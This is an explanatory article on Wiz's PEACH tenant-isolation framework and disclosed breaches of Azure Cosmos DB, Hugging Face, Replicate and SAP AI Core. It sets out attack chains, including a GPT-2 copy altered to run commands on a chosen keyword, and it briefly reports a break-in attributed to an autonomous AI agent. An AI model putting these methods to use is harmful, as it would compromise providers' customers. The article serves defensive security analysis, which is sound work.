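# Wiz's PEACH framework for tenant isolation and its use on AI service providers

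## How PEACH assesses the separation between cloud customers

PEACH is a method for judging how well a cloud service keeps its customers apart when they share machines. Wiz, a cloud security company that now belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, published it in 2022. The name stands for the five things a reviewer checks: privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene. Wiz's researchers based the method on flaws they had found in cloud services and reported to the providers. They have since broken through the separation between customers on several services that run AI models.

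### Why customers share machines

Cloud providers put many customers on the same hardware, and often in the same software, because many computers would sit idle for much of the day if each customer had a separate one. *Cloud-10 Multi Tenancy and Physical Security*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, gives lower cost as one of the main reasons for sharing. Each customer of such a service is a tenant, and tenant isolation means the measures that stop one tenant from reading or changing another's data or workloads. Cross-tenant access occurs when a tenant gets past these measures without permission. The PEACH term for the underlying failure is isolation escape.

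Virtual machines and containers provide much of the separation between customers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separate from the others on the same hardware. A container is a packaged program that runs apart from other programs but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers cost less to run, but the shared kernel is a weak point because a program that breaks out of its container reaches the machine underneath. Engineers call this a container escape. Many services manage their containers with Kubernetes, software that treats a group of machines as one cluster. Each machine in the cluster is a node, and a pod is a set of containers that run together on one node.

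The control plane underlies all this. It consists of the provider's own systems for creating customers' resources and granting access to them. Lateral movement is when an intruder goes from one compromised system to others in the same environment, often using secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system.

Customers see very little of these arrangements. In *CloudSafetyNet*, Priebe, Muthukumaran and colleagues pointed out that tenants have to trust the provider's mechanisms, and that a misconfiguration or bug can leak data despite the provider's best efforts.

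In 2021 and 2022, researchers found a series of flaws that broke this trust. ExtraReplica, which Wiz disclosed to Microsoft in January 2022, could have let an attacker read other customers' databases in a PostgreSQL service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Wiz's *Resources* page for the framework lists ten such cases. The providers fixed them, but Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* says there was little public discussion about how to prevent such flaws across the industry. Vendors had no common language for isolation and no baseline for what customers could expect of them. They also had no standard for transparency, so some described their defences in detail and others hardly at all.

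Eight people from Société Générale, Google, Vectra AI, Netflix, Coalfire, IBM and Cisco commented on the drafts. Amazon Web Services also reviewed the whitepaper. Microsoft is not listed as a commenter or reviewer, though the framework's worked example uses one of its services.

### The review

A review begins with the interfaces, meaning any part of the service that takes input from customers, such as a web form or a file upload. The reviewer lists them all and judges the complexity of each, which Wiz's *How to leverage generative AI in cloud apps* defines as the degree of control an attacker would have over how the system processes the input. A dropdown menu is very simple because the user can only pick from the developer's options, while an interface that runs any code the customer supplies is extremely complex. The reviewer treats complexity as a predictor of vulnerability, reasoning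 that the more a customer can make a system do, the more likely it is that one of those things is harmful.

Next, the reviewer asks whether tenants share the interface or each have their own copy. The copies may be separated physically, or only by virtual machines or the software's logic. For each duplicated interface, the reviewer identifies the security boundary, the mechanism that separates one tenant's copy from another's. Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* distinguishes six types of boundary. According to Resilient Cyber's *Troublesome Tenants*, the whitepaper divides them into primary boundaries, which can stand alone, and secondary boundaries, which can only reinforce a primary one.

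| Boundary | What separates the tenants | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware separation | Different physical machines | Primary |
| Hardware virtualization | Different virtual machines on shared hardware | Primary |
| Containerization | Different containers on shared hardware or in a shared virtual machine | Primary |
| Data segmentation | Shared storage, with unique keys to encrypt each tenant's data or authorize access to it | Primary |
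| Network segmentation | Different machines on one network, divided into single-tenant private networks | Secondary |
| Identity segmentation | A role for each tenant, with every action on other tenants' resources denied by default | Secondary |

Although the whitepaper calls containers and data segmentation "primary", it rates containers as not especially effective on their own and data segmentation as a low level of isolation that depends on careful handling of keys.

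A reviewer can learn little about how well the provider built a boundary from its type, so they assess this using the five hardening factors. Wiz sets out requirements for each factor.

Privilege hardening means that tenants and hosts (the machines that run tenants' work) have only minimum permissions in the service environment. No tenant can read or write another's data unless the tenants involved have explicitly approved it, and no host can read or write to another host. The service verifies privileges before it carries out an operation. For example, a machine that backs up one customer's database should be unable to open any other customer's.

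For encryption hardening, the provider encrypts all data that belongs to or relates to a tenant with a key unique to that tenant, both in storage and in transit, regardless of the architecture. If two customers' files are on the same disk, someone who steals one customer's key can read only that customer's files. The provider also encrypts the logs of a tenant's activity with a secret that only the tenant and the control plane share.

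Authentication hardening requires traffic in both directions between each tenant and the control plane to be authenticated with a key or certificate unique to that tenant. The service must also validate these keys and block self-signed ones. A self-signed certificate may be accurate, but only its creator vouches for it.

Connectivity hardening has the most detailed rules. By default, hosts can connect only to the hosts that the control plane uses. The tenants involved can approve exceptions, for instance to copy a database from one host to another. Hosts must also refuse unapproved incoming connections, in case an attacker has removed the outgoing limits on a compromised host. Tenants can reach only approved outside resources, whether those are elsewhere in the service or on the internet.

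Hygiene requires that the interface, the data store and the host underneath hold no secrets that would let a tenant log in to another tenant's environment or decrypt another tenant's communications or logs. They must also hold no built-in software or source code that would help an intruder explore the environment or move through it. Each tenant's logs must be inaccessible to other tenants, and the logs a tenant can read must contain no information about anyone else. *Hell's Keychain*, a flaw that Wiz researchers found in an IBM Cloud database service in August 2022, shows why the rule on secrets matters. IBM had left credentials in plain text in several places, and pods could reach the interface that controls Kubernetes. Wiz blamed the combination of scattered credentials and loose network controls.

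Finally, the reviewer draws the architecture as an abstract diagram and fills in a table of implementation details, which doubles as a checklist for the five factors. According to Resilient Cyber's description of the whitepaper's procedure, the reviewer also decides on an isolation level for each interface. But neither the modelling guide nor Wiz's *PEACH*, the introductory page of the project's GitHub repository, gives a scale for turning the factors into a score. An average would be misleading, because Wiz holds that the weakest link limits the strength of the whole boundary. Two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same service, because they must judge for themselves how complex each interface is and how much separation it needs.

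### What a provider can do with the result

Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* offers three remedies. A provider can simplify an interface by limiting it to the input it needs, such as by replacing a free text box with a menu, and by tightening the security of its programming interfaces. It can improve separation by hardening the existing boundary, replacing it with a stronger type or adding one of a different type. It can also increase duplication by giving each tenant or region its own copy of a function that all tenants had shared, so that a flaw in one copy exposes fewer tenants.

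The most important rule for AI services in the guide to improvement is that a container is usually adequate to isolate a simple interface but not enough on its own for a complex one. A well-hardened infrastructure-level boundary, such as a virtual machine, is suitable for both. According to the whitepaper, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, any single application-level boundary around a non-simple interface "should be assumed breachable", and the provider needs an independent second boundary behind it. The second boundary should be of a different type, because the same flaw may breach two boundaries of the same type.

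Even virtualization can leak a little information between tenants, a problem PEACH does not discuss at length. Tenants on the same hardware share processor caches and memory, so one tenant can sometimes infer another's activity from tiny delays. Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* says that in the worst case, an attacker could steal cryptographic keys. Only separate hardware removes this sharing entirely, and few services would pay for it.

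The reason for the warning about over-isolation is that duplicating components takes money and staff time. Resilient Cyber notes that the added complexity can also bring new vulnerabilities. Wiz advises providers to duplicate the complex components first and to separate tenants no more than necessary, given their budget, compliance requirements and the sensitivity of the data. Weak isolation can be a reasonable choice, a view the Resilient Cyber walkthrough describes as refreshing in a security document.

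Wiz also warns that a service may drift from its design after launch as engineers add functions or build something slightly different from the plan. It therefore wants a review at the design stage and another before every major release, with automatic tests in between to check whether the boundaries work as designed.

### ChaosDB

The framework's worked example is a flaw in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database service. The service included Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code to explore data. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021) records that Microsoft had enabled the feature by default.

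Wiz's *Case Study* describes the attack in five steps. The researchers opened a notebook in their own account and exploited a flaw to gain full administrator rights. They then removed the locally set firewall rules, which let them reach the internal network. A management server there accepted a self-signed certificate and returned other tenants' encrypted access keys. The server also supplied certificates for other services, including an administrative certificate that decrypted the keys.

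On paper the isolation looked good. To the best of Wiz's understanding, each tenant's notebook ran in a container, and the container sat inside a virtual machine. That is two boundaries of different types, which is roughly what the framework recommends for a tool that runs customers' code. Wiz nevertheless finds a gap under every factor:

- Privilege: the virtual machine allocated to a tenant had access to a shared administrative certificate.
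- Encryption: a shared key encrypted the tenants' access keys, so whoever could decrypt one could decrypt them all.
- Authentication: the management server did not validate the self-signed certificate.
- Connectivity: the network limits applied only inside the container, where an intruder with administrator rights could delete them, and the container could reach the system that manages the containers.
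- Hygiene: a tenant could get at certificates and keys that had nothing to do with that tenant's work.

In this account, the researchers reached other tenants' data over a network that didn't block them, using credentials that gave access to that data. They didn't break the virtual machine's own isolation at any step. The word "well-hardened" is therefore important in the rule about virtualization, because a virtual machine keeps tenants apart only if it doesn't contain, and can't reach, anything that belongs to other tenants.

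The five gaps overlap, though. The administrative certificate counts as a gap in both privilege and hygiene, so a tally of five out of five overstates how many separate mistakes Microsoft made. ChaosDB is also a poor test of PEACH, because Wiz derived the framework partly from that flaw.

Wiz and Microsoft described the damage differently. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* reports unrestricted access to the databases of several thousand customers. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) says that the flaw was reported on August 12, 2021, that the company mitigated it immediately, and that its investigation indicated no access to customer data by researchers or third parties. The two accounts are compatible if Wiz meant that the keys could open the databases, not that anyone had used them to do so.

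### CosmosEscape

Four years later Wiz broke into the same service by another route. *CosmosEscape*, published on July 30, 2026, describes an attack through Gremlin, a query language for data stored as a network of linked items. Cosmos DB translated each Gremlin query into program code and ran it under restrictions meant to limit it to database operations. The restrictions did not sufficiently account for reflection, a feature that lets a running program inspect and call other parts of itself. By querying their own database, the researchers could therefore run any code on the gateway, the component that handles queries for many customers at once.

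The gateway needed each account's primary key to fetch that account's data, and it used a signing key to get those primary keys. The signing key worked for every tenant, in every region and for every query language the service offered. An attacker with this key could have read and changed any Cosmos DB database, including those behind Microsoft Teams and Copilot. The key also gave access to a directory of accounts, where an attacker could look up a particular organisation. Databases on private networks were exposed too, because the gateway enforced the network limits.

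Wiz does not sort these failures under the five factors, but its definitions make the sorting fairly easy. The interface was complex because it turned queries into running code, and tenants shared it. The signing key violated the hygiene rule on secrets and the privilege rule on other tenants' data. The private networks were a secondary boundary that depended on the gateway, so they failed when it did. A reviewer who worked through the checklist with full knowledge of the architecture would probably have flagged the signing key, though outsiders may not have been able to obtain that knowledge.

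In the report, Wiz advises putting at least one strong boundary, with a small and heavily audited surface, around anything a tenant can execute, and treating everything inside that boundary as untrusted. The issue was reported on November 20, 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point within two days. Replacing the platform-wide key took until July 2026 because the service's design relied on it. Microsoft says it reviewed the access logs and found no unauthorized activity apart from the researchers' testing.

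Customers cannot check that assurance. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) points out that Microsoft issued no advisory or entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, and that neither company has stated how long the weakness existed or what period the log review covered. In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal as *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSPI said that sensitive data often ends up in Cosmos DB, but cautioned that such discoveries turn up periodically across cloud services.

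### Limits and reception

PEACH models one threat, unauthorized access between tenants. Wiz presents it as one part of threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. Wiz does not present it as a substitute for general guidance on cloud architecture. PEACH focuses on complex customer-facing interfaces to keep the analysis manageable, so a reviewer could follow it faithfully and still miss a dishonest employee or a stolen customer password. It builds on earlier isolation guidance from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

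Much of a PEACH assessment depends on what vendors disclose. The whitepaper urges them to publish the essentials of their isolation design and to disclose serious failures. In its repository, Wiz directs customers to a list of questions for vendors and invites outsiders to contribute case studies. Wiz said at the launch that it was already using PEACH to review its own product designs, and Help Net Security's *Wiz releases PEACH framework for cloud applications* noted that the company was offering the framework for free.

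There are few signs of adoption elsewhere. Resilient Cyber's long walkthrough is favourable, but it explains the method more than it tests it. In 2023 Amitai Cohen of Wiz discussed tenant isolation on a podcast, and the show notes on Play Podcasts (2023) link to both PEACH and an OWASP Cloud Tenant Isolation Project. That project seems to have stalled early. Its repository listing, OWASP's *www-project-cloud-tenant-isolation* (2024), shows no release and 17 commits by two contributors, the last on May 28, 2023.

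Wiz extended the method to AI in 2023, with advice for companies that build products on someone else's generative model. Wiz treats a prompt box as a highly complex interface unless the developer knows how the system handles prompts, since some services run code in response to them. Tenants can safely share a base model, which does not change as they use it and holds none of their data. A model trained further on a customer's private data should serve only that customer. Wiz considers filters on prompts and responses weak boundaries, useful only in addition to stronger ones. Hosted model platforms, which train, store or run customers' AI models on their own machines, have a harder problem because they routinely run customers' code.

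## Hugging Face and Replicate: uploaded models that ran as code

### When a model is a program

An AI model is mostly weights, numbers that a computer adjusts during training, but the file that stores them can also be a program. Many developers save models with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. Pickle saves a model as a list of instructions, which a computer carries out to load it. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that anyone who controls those instructions can make the computer run code of their choosing, and Python's documentation warns about this.

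Replicate, a platform that hosts and runs models for customers, accepts code more openly. Its packaging tool, Cog, bundles a model with its software dependencies and a small web server into a container, which the developer uploads. The container includes the developer's own prediction code, which Replicate has to run for the model to work.

By Wiz's definition, both kinds of upload are therefore about as complex as an interface can be. A model upload looks like file storage, and a reviewer who treated it that way would rate its complexity far too low.

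Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models, developed a simpler format called safetensors. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file consists of a header of up to 100 megabytes, which describes the model's weights (arrays of numbers), followed by the weights themselves. It contains no instructions to carry out. The format applies the first PEACH remedy, which is to limit an interface to the input it needs. This takes very little away from customers, because most people who share a model only want to share its weights. Safetensors is now the default format on the hub.

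Pickle is still used, though. *DITTO* (2026) reports a survey of 10,023 recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face, of which 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models. Hugging Face's scanner had returned results for 8,859 files in the survey. It rated 5,840 safe and 21 unsafe, and labeled the other 2,998 "caution", which leaves the decision to the user.

Download figures make pickle look more dominant than that, but they may overstate its use. *PickleFuzzer* cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) puts downloads of repositories that hold both pickle and safetensors versions at 1.70 billion a month, and many of those users may have loaded the safetensors version. Owners often keep the pickle version for compatibility with older software.

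Safetensors also can't simplify an interface built to accept programs. A Cog container holds the developer's code whatever format its weights are in, and so does an application on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service for AI applications.

### Hugging Face

Wiz released its findings about Hugging Face on April 4, 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. Wiz's researchers found one path into shared systems through Spaces and another through Hugging Face's inference services, which run a trained model on a user's input and return its predictions.

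To test Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets people try a model without installing it, Wiz's researchers changed a copy of GPT-2, a freely available language model, so that it would run their code when loaded. They uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction, and the code ran on Hugging Face's machines. A later version answered questions normally and ran commands only when it received a chosen keyword.

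Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and marked the dangerous ones. It ran marked models anyway because its community still used the format. The scanner could warn users before they downloaded a model, but it didn't protect the platform itself.

The test model ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster hosted by Amazon. From the pod, the researchers could query the metadata service, which gives a cloud machine information about itself, including credentials that prove its identity. The service returned the credentials of the node, the machine running the pod. The researchers used them to take on the node's role in the cluster, list all the pods and read secrets associated with their own pod. The node's default permissions also helped them find the cluster's name, which they needed and had failed to guess.

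Wiz describes this as using container escape techniques, but in the steps it sets out, Wiz used the pod to take on its host's identity over the network, without breaking the container's separation from the kernel. Before the research began, Wiz had seen this insecure default in Amazon's Kubernetes service often enough to build a public training exercise around it.

Wiz's accounts differ on how far the researchers got. In the main report, Wiz shows that the secrets made lateral movement possible and says that access to other customers' models could have followed. In a shorter incident entry, Wiz states that the researchers achieved cross-tenant access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. The weaker claim is safer to rely on because it matches the steps Wiz documents in the main report.

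Wiz recommended closing this path by using a newer version of the metadata service and limiting how many network hops its replies can travel, so that they reach the machine but not the pods running on it.

Spaces had a different weakness. A customer can supply a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a container, and Hugging Face builds the container and runs it. The researchers first put their code in the part of the Dockerfile that runs when the finished app starts, but found that environment "quite restrictive and isolated". They then moved the code to the build stage, where Hugging Face assembles the container image, the stored package from which a container starts.

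The build machine was connected to an internal registry that stored images for many customers. Hugging Face had not limited each build to its own customer's images, so the researchers could have downloaded or overwritten every image in the registry. An attacker could have replaced another customer's app with a malicious version without breaking into the environment where it ran. Wiz advised Hugging Face to require authentication even for internal registries and to restrict who can reach them.

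The first step of a PEACH review, listing the interfaces, matters a good deal here because a single Dockerfile let Spaces customers run code in two environments with different protections, one that built the app and one that ran it. A reviewer who listed only the running app as an interface would have approved Spaces, even after testing the app thoroughly.

In its response, Hugging Face acknowledged shortcomings in its sandboxed environments and said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It considered banning pickle or doing nothing, but chose a middle ground "for now": clearer documentation, scanning with visible warnings, support for safetensors, and more segmentation around the areas where models run. It said it might stop supporting pickle in the future. The company complained that large technology firms and the open-source projects it depends on had been mostly silent,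 leaving it to work out and pay for the controls.

The segmentation is the most important of these measures for tenant isolation, but Hugging Face gave the least detail about it. By the time of the announcement, Hugging Face was using Wiz's products to monitor its cloud, so the two companies' accounts are not independent.

### Replicate

Wiz had reported its Replicate finding in January 2024, and The Hacker News (2024) covered the published research that May. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes building a malicious Cog container, uploading it and interacting with it through Replicate's ordinary interface. This gave the researchers administrator rights inside their own container, which ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster.

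The pod was not privileged, so the researchers could not easily escape to the node. It also had no Kubernetes service account, the identity a pod uses to send commands to the cluster, so they could not take a route like the one they had used at Hugging Face.

Network isolation was weaker, because the researchers' container shared its network with another container in the same pod, which had an open connection to a Redis server, a fast data store. Containers in a pod normally share a network, but Wiz notes that development teams are often unaware of this. The traffic was unencrypted, and the researchers' container had permission to capture and forge network traffic. They read the traffic and learned that the server ran a queue of prediction requests, which appeared to serve many customers.

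Redis required a password for new connections, and the researchers couldn't find one in their pod. But the neighbouring container had already logged in, so they inserted their own messages into its open connection, and the server accepted them.

Each request in the queue included the customer's prompt, details of the model and the user, and an address for notifications about the prediction's progress. To prove that one account could interfere with another, the researchers redirected the notifications for a request from a second account of their own to a server they controlled. The server received the prompt and then the output, and the researchers showed that it could also alter the output.

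This demonstration is more complete than the one at Hugging Face because it ends with one account obtaining another's data. The larger claim, that an attacker could have reached the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers, depends on the researchers' interpretation of the queue's purpose. They had good evidence for that interpretation because they could inspect the server. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

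Replicate deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours, according to nickstenning's post *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* on the company's blog. It encrypted all internal traffic and removed certain network privileges from model containers. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Both changes harden the existing boundary. They should stop a model from reading or forging other customers' traffic, but neither gives each customer a separate queue. If the queue is still shared, anyone who finds another way into it could reach many customers' requests.

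At the end of its report, Wiz calls the flaw "ultimately an isolation issue" and "a great opportunity to mention PEACH". It then briefly describes the framework but does not use it to review Replicate's design.

### The failures under the five factors

Wiz has not published a classification of these failures by hardening factor. The classification below is an interpretation of Wiz's definitions, modeled on its ChaosDB case study.

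| Factor | Hugging Face inference | Hugging Face Spaces, build stage | Replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A pod could take on its node's role | A build could overwrite other customers' images | A model container could capture and forge network traffic |
| Encryption | No failure reported | No failure reported | Traffic to the queue was in plain text |
| Authentication | The metadata service gave a pod the machine's credentials | The registry probably lacked proper authentication, judging by Wiz's advice | One logged-in connection gave access to many customers' requests |
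| Connectivity | A pod could reach the metadata service | Any build could reach a registry that many customers shared | A model shared a network with a container that Replicate relied on |
| Hygiene | Secrets within reach allowed lateral movement | No failure reported | No failure found; the pod held no queue password |

Some of these entries are debatable. The metadata service's behaviour could count as only a privilege failure, and "no failure reported" may only mean that Wiz had no reason to look. The PEACH rules on connectivity deal mainly with traffic between hosts, so a reviewer who applied them literally might have missed the dangerous connection at Replicate, which was inside a single pod.

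PEACH's hygiene rule on built-in software gives almost no protection on platforms like these, because a customer who uploads a whole container can include any tools they like.

The researchers did not have to escape from a container in any of the three cases. (They later escaped from one at Replicate through a flaw in NVIDIA's software that Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) presented in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*.) Putting each pod in its own virtual machine, as the PEACH rule on complex interfaces might suggest, would therefore have helped less than one might expect. At Replicate, the neighbouring container and its open connection would have been inside the virtual machine with the attacker. The boundary has to separate the customer's code from everything the provider trusts, which at Replicate meant separating two containers in one pod.

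### Isolation on model hubs in 2026

Wiz's reports cover single attacks on platforms that have since changed. *Your Space is My Zone*, by Gu, Pu and colleagues (June 2026), is broader and more recent. It studies applications built around AI models on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, a Chinese hub. To see how the platforms isolate these applications, the researchers read the documentation and any open-source components. They also deployed a private chatbot on the platforms and built it to run whatever commands they typed, which let them inspect its privileges and network from the inside.

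Gu and colleagues also checked the isolation between apps on the three platforms, all of which used Kubernetes. They found no network isolation failures, exposed service account tokens or insecure connections to storage. The first two checks cover weaknesses close to those Wiz had looked for or exploited in 2024, so the result suggests that the platforms have improved, or at least that the easy mistakes are gone. It doesn't rule out unknown flaws, and the checks concerned apps that were already running, the part of Spaces that had also withstood Wiz's testing.

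Isolation between the users of a single app was poor on all three platforms. Requests from different people could share a container, its logs and the context in which the code ran. The platforms left it to developers to clear temporary files between sessions. A malicious user who took over an app could therefore wait to attack the next person who used it.

Whether this counts as a failure of tenant isolation depends on who the tenant is. If the tenant is the developer who published the app, the boundary is in the right place. But Replicate directly bills the people who use an app, so they are customers of the platform too. In PEACH terms, they share an interface that may be highly complex.

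Gu and colleagues then built a scanner and ran it on 972,546 public apps, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. Hugging Face accounted for 938,602 of them, Replicate for 25,340 and ModelScope for 8,604. The scanner flagged 1,442 places where a user's input might run as code. The researchers checked a random sample of 300 by hand and found that 83 were real, which suggests about 400 in all. Another 139,475 apps used Gradio, a popular tool for building web interfaces, in versions with at least one known flaw that can let outsiders run code. That count is based only on version numbers, so many of those apps may not be exploitable.

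Logs were another weak point. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing an app's logs only to the app's developer, but any user could get the logs of any public app by another route. Replicate's logs were open to anyone who had the right 26-character identifier, which is impractical to guess. The scanner identified 9,372 apps that recorded what users typed, including 62 that logged personal medical data. It also flagged 936 apps for writing secrets to their logs, but only 94 of the 500 that the researchers checked had done so. The platforms fairly clearly broke PEACH's hygiene rule on logs, even where a developer's carelessness put the data there.

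The study also found an authentication failure that could give one customer access to another's private app. Hugging Face let people reuse the names of deleted accounts, and its access tokens stayed valid for up to 24 hours after the account and app were deleted. An attacker could register a name that a company seemed likely to want, create a private app, obtain a token, and then delete the app and account. If the company then registered that name and created an app with the same title, the old token would give the attacker access to it. Account names can often be guessed, since 4,329 of the 8,462 organisational accounts with apps on Hugging Face had the same name as an organisation on GitHub, the code-sharing site. App names are harder to guess, as only 515 of those accounts' 10,548 apps exactly matched the name of a GitHub project. The attacker would also have to keep renewing the token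 until the company registered.

All three platforms let apps connect to any outside address through the standard web ports, which PEACH's connectivity rules forbid unless someone has approved the destination. A strict ban would be awkward for apps that call outside services, but open connections make it easy for a malicious app to send users' data away. The researchers found 27 apps with backdoors, some more than a year old, and 43 with code for mining cryptocurrency. Some of the miners ran during the build stage to avoid detection at runtime, exploiting the same lack of attention to that stage that Wiz had found in Spaces.

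The scan covered only public apps, so it provides no direct evidence about those that companies run privately. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the platforms, and Hugging Face fixed several issues and paid the researchers $2,369. Some platform-level problems, including the exposed logs, were still open when they wrote the paper.

A month after the study appeared, an intruder reached Hugging Face's internal systems through a different interface. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the July break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. Security Magazine reported that the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine for processing datasets. The intruder then gained access to the node, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Wiz had shown in 2024 that an uploaded model could do much the same. Hugging Face found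 no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, but in mid-July it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

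## SAP AI Core: training jobs inside a trusted internal network

### What a training service holds

SAP, the German business software company, offers AI Core as a shared service on which customers train and run AI models. SAP's entry in the British government's catalogue of cloud services lists AI Core's main functions as running pipelines (chains of processing steps), answering requests to trained models, and connecting to the customer's own cloud infrastructure.

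That last function makes a training service a more valuable target than a library of models. A company's training data often sits in its own cloud accounts, so AI Core needs keys to fetch it. Registering these keys is routine, and SAP's guide to the service has a section on it. Anyone who steals the keys from AI Core can use them to reach accounts at Amazon or Microsoft that SAP does not run.

Wiz's researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could get those keys. They started as an SAP customer with permission to create AI projects, and they published five findings in *SAPwned* on July 17, 2024. The attack required basic permissions on the platform, as SecurityWeek's *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* points out, so an outsider would first have needed an account or a stolen login.

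A customer describes a training job in a workflow file, and AI Core starts a pod that matches the description and runs the customer's code in it. A training job is a program, as an uploaded model can be, so the researchers could run their own code inside SAP's cluster without exploiting a flaw.

### The network filter

SAP's admission controller, the Kubernetes component that accepts or rejects each new pod's settings, rejected every dangerous security option the researchers initially tried, including administrator rights. Their pod also had extremely limited network access. SAP enforced that limit with Istio, an open-source tool for managing traffic between services. SC Media likened Istio to a firewall between tenants and the internal network. Istio's proxy, a program that relays and filters traffic, ran in a second container beside the customer's own.

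The admission controller did not block two settings. One let the customer's container see into the processes of the proxy's container, where the researchers found Istio's configuration and an access token for its central server. The other let customers choose the user account that ran their code. SAP had ruled out only the administrator's account, so the researchers chose the proxy's. Istio exempts its proxy from the traffic rules, so their code was exempt too. They could scan the internal network, and the token let them read configurations that helped them understand what was on it.

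This first finding resembles the firewall failure in ChaosDB because in both cases the customer's code could interfere with the limits that were supposed to contain it. In ChaosDB, the researchers deleted the firewall rules. SAP's customers could not delete the rules, but they could take on an identity that the rules did not cover.

The workflow file is itself an interface because it gives the customer some control over how the pod runs. A training service has to accept almost any program, but it rarely needs to let customers choose which account the program runs under. SAP could have allowed a short list of settings and rejected all others. In the one part of the interface where it was practical, this would have applied the first PEACH remedy, which is to limit input to what the service needs.

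### Behind the filter

The other four findings came from three kinds of internal service, none of which asked the researchers for a password.

The second finding was a server running Loki, a program that collects logs. On request, the server returned its full configuration, including the keys it used to store logs with Amazon. Those keys gave access to a large archive of logs from AI Core's own services and from customers' pods.

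SAP says the logs from its services aren't sensitive, but it's unclear from Wiz's report whether that includes the logs from customers' pods. Those are the greater worry, because a training job can write anything to its log. Gu and colleagues found that some of the apps they scanned had logged medical data. The PEACH rule on logs also applies even if the contents aren't sensitive.

Third, the researchers found six file shares on Amazon's Elastic File System. Anyone who could reach the shares over the network could view and edit their files, a default setting that Wiz says is commonly left unchanged. The shares held large amounts of code and training data, with a folder for each customer ID. The researchers could list the folders of many different customers, which is the clearest evidence of cross-tenant access in Wiz's report.

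The fourth finding concerned Tiller, the server component of version 2 of Helm, a tool that installs software on Kubernetes clusters. By default, Tiller accepts instructions without authentication. The researchers queried it and obtained read and write credentials for SAP's internal registry of container images and for its Artifactory server, which stores software builds. An attacker could have used them to copy commercial secrets or to plant malicious code in software that SAP would later run. Planting code this way would be a supply-chain attack, a risk similar to the one Wiz had found in Hugging Face's shared registry.

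The fifth finding involved the same server, Tiller, which could install software as well as answer queries. The researchers used it to install a package that started a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. With those rights, an attacker could have entered other customers' pods, stolen their models and data, or changed their models' outputs.

An attacker could also have read the keys that customers had stored. The researchers tested this on their own account and retrieved its keys to Amazon storage, SAP's HANA database service and Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, all in plain text. The same query returned an SAP key to images on Google's container registry, and the researchers confirmed that the key allowed changes.

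Wiz's summary lists customers' cloud credentials among the things the researchers could access, but the only customer credentials the report describes them retrieving are their own. It is sound to infer that they could have retrieved other customers' credentials too, because their administrator rights covered the whole cluster. Those rights also meant they could prove the point without opening anyone else's accounts.

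### One control for everything

Wiz says Istio was the main obstacle, and that once the researchers were past it, several internal services required no further authentication. SAP had treated the internal network as trusted. Wiz draws a lesson about defence in depth, which means layering protections so that an intruder who defeats one still faces another. It argues that hardening the internal services could have turned a complete takeover into "a minor security incident".

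SAP had other protections, but extra protections add depth only if they guard the same thing. The admission controller refused much of what the researchers asked for, and the report describes no escape from a container. However, the container protected the machine underneath, while only Istio stood between a customer's code and the internal services.

Wiz does not mention PEACH in its SAP report. The table below sorts the findings by an interpretation of the PEACH definitions.

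| Finding | What it opened | Main failure | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network filter | The internal network | Connectivity: a job could exempt itself from the limits | Privilege: a customer could take on the proxy's identity; hygiene: an Istio token was within reach |
| Logging server | Logs from SAP's services and customers' pods | Hygiene: the configuration contained cloud keys | Authentication: the server gave its configuration to any caller |
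| File shares | Customers' code and training data | Authentication: the shares required no credentials | Privilege: one tenant could view and edit another's files |
| Helm server, reading | SAP's image registry and software builds | Authentication: the server answered any caller | Hygiene: its answers contained registry credentials |
| Helm server, writing | The whole cluster and customers' keys | Authentication: the server obeyed any caller | Privilege: it could grant administrator rights over the cluster |

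Encryption is harder to judge because Wiz does not say how SAP encrypted stored data. The researchers could, however, read the file shares and retrieve their own keys in plain text. Encrypting the disks would not have helped, because a system that decrypts files for every caller would do the same for an intruder. A separate key for each tenant, stored outside the cluster, might have protected the files.

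Authentication appears in four of the five rows and matters more here than connectivity. PEACH lets hosts connect by default to the machines the control plane uses, and the Helm server was arguably one of those. A reviewer who applied the connectivity rule literally could therefore have allowed the most dangerous connection in the cluster. The authentication rule has no such exception, so applying it would have identified that connection as a problem.

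### The most useful single repair

Fixing the network filter would have blocked this attack at the first step, and every later finding depended on getting past it. But SAP would still have relied on that one control to protect the same open services, and the next person to find a way around it would have reached all of them.

Securing the Helm server would probably have limited the damage most. SAP could have required authentication, or moved the server to a network that customers' jobs could not reach even without the filter. Either change would have closed the route the researchers used to get the registry credentials, control of the cluster and customers' keys for other clouds, and the worst consequences would have stayed inside AI Core.

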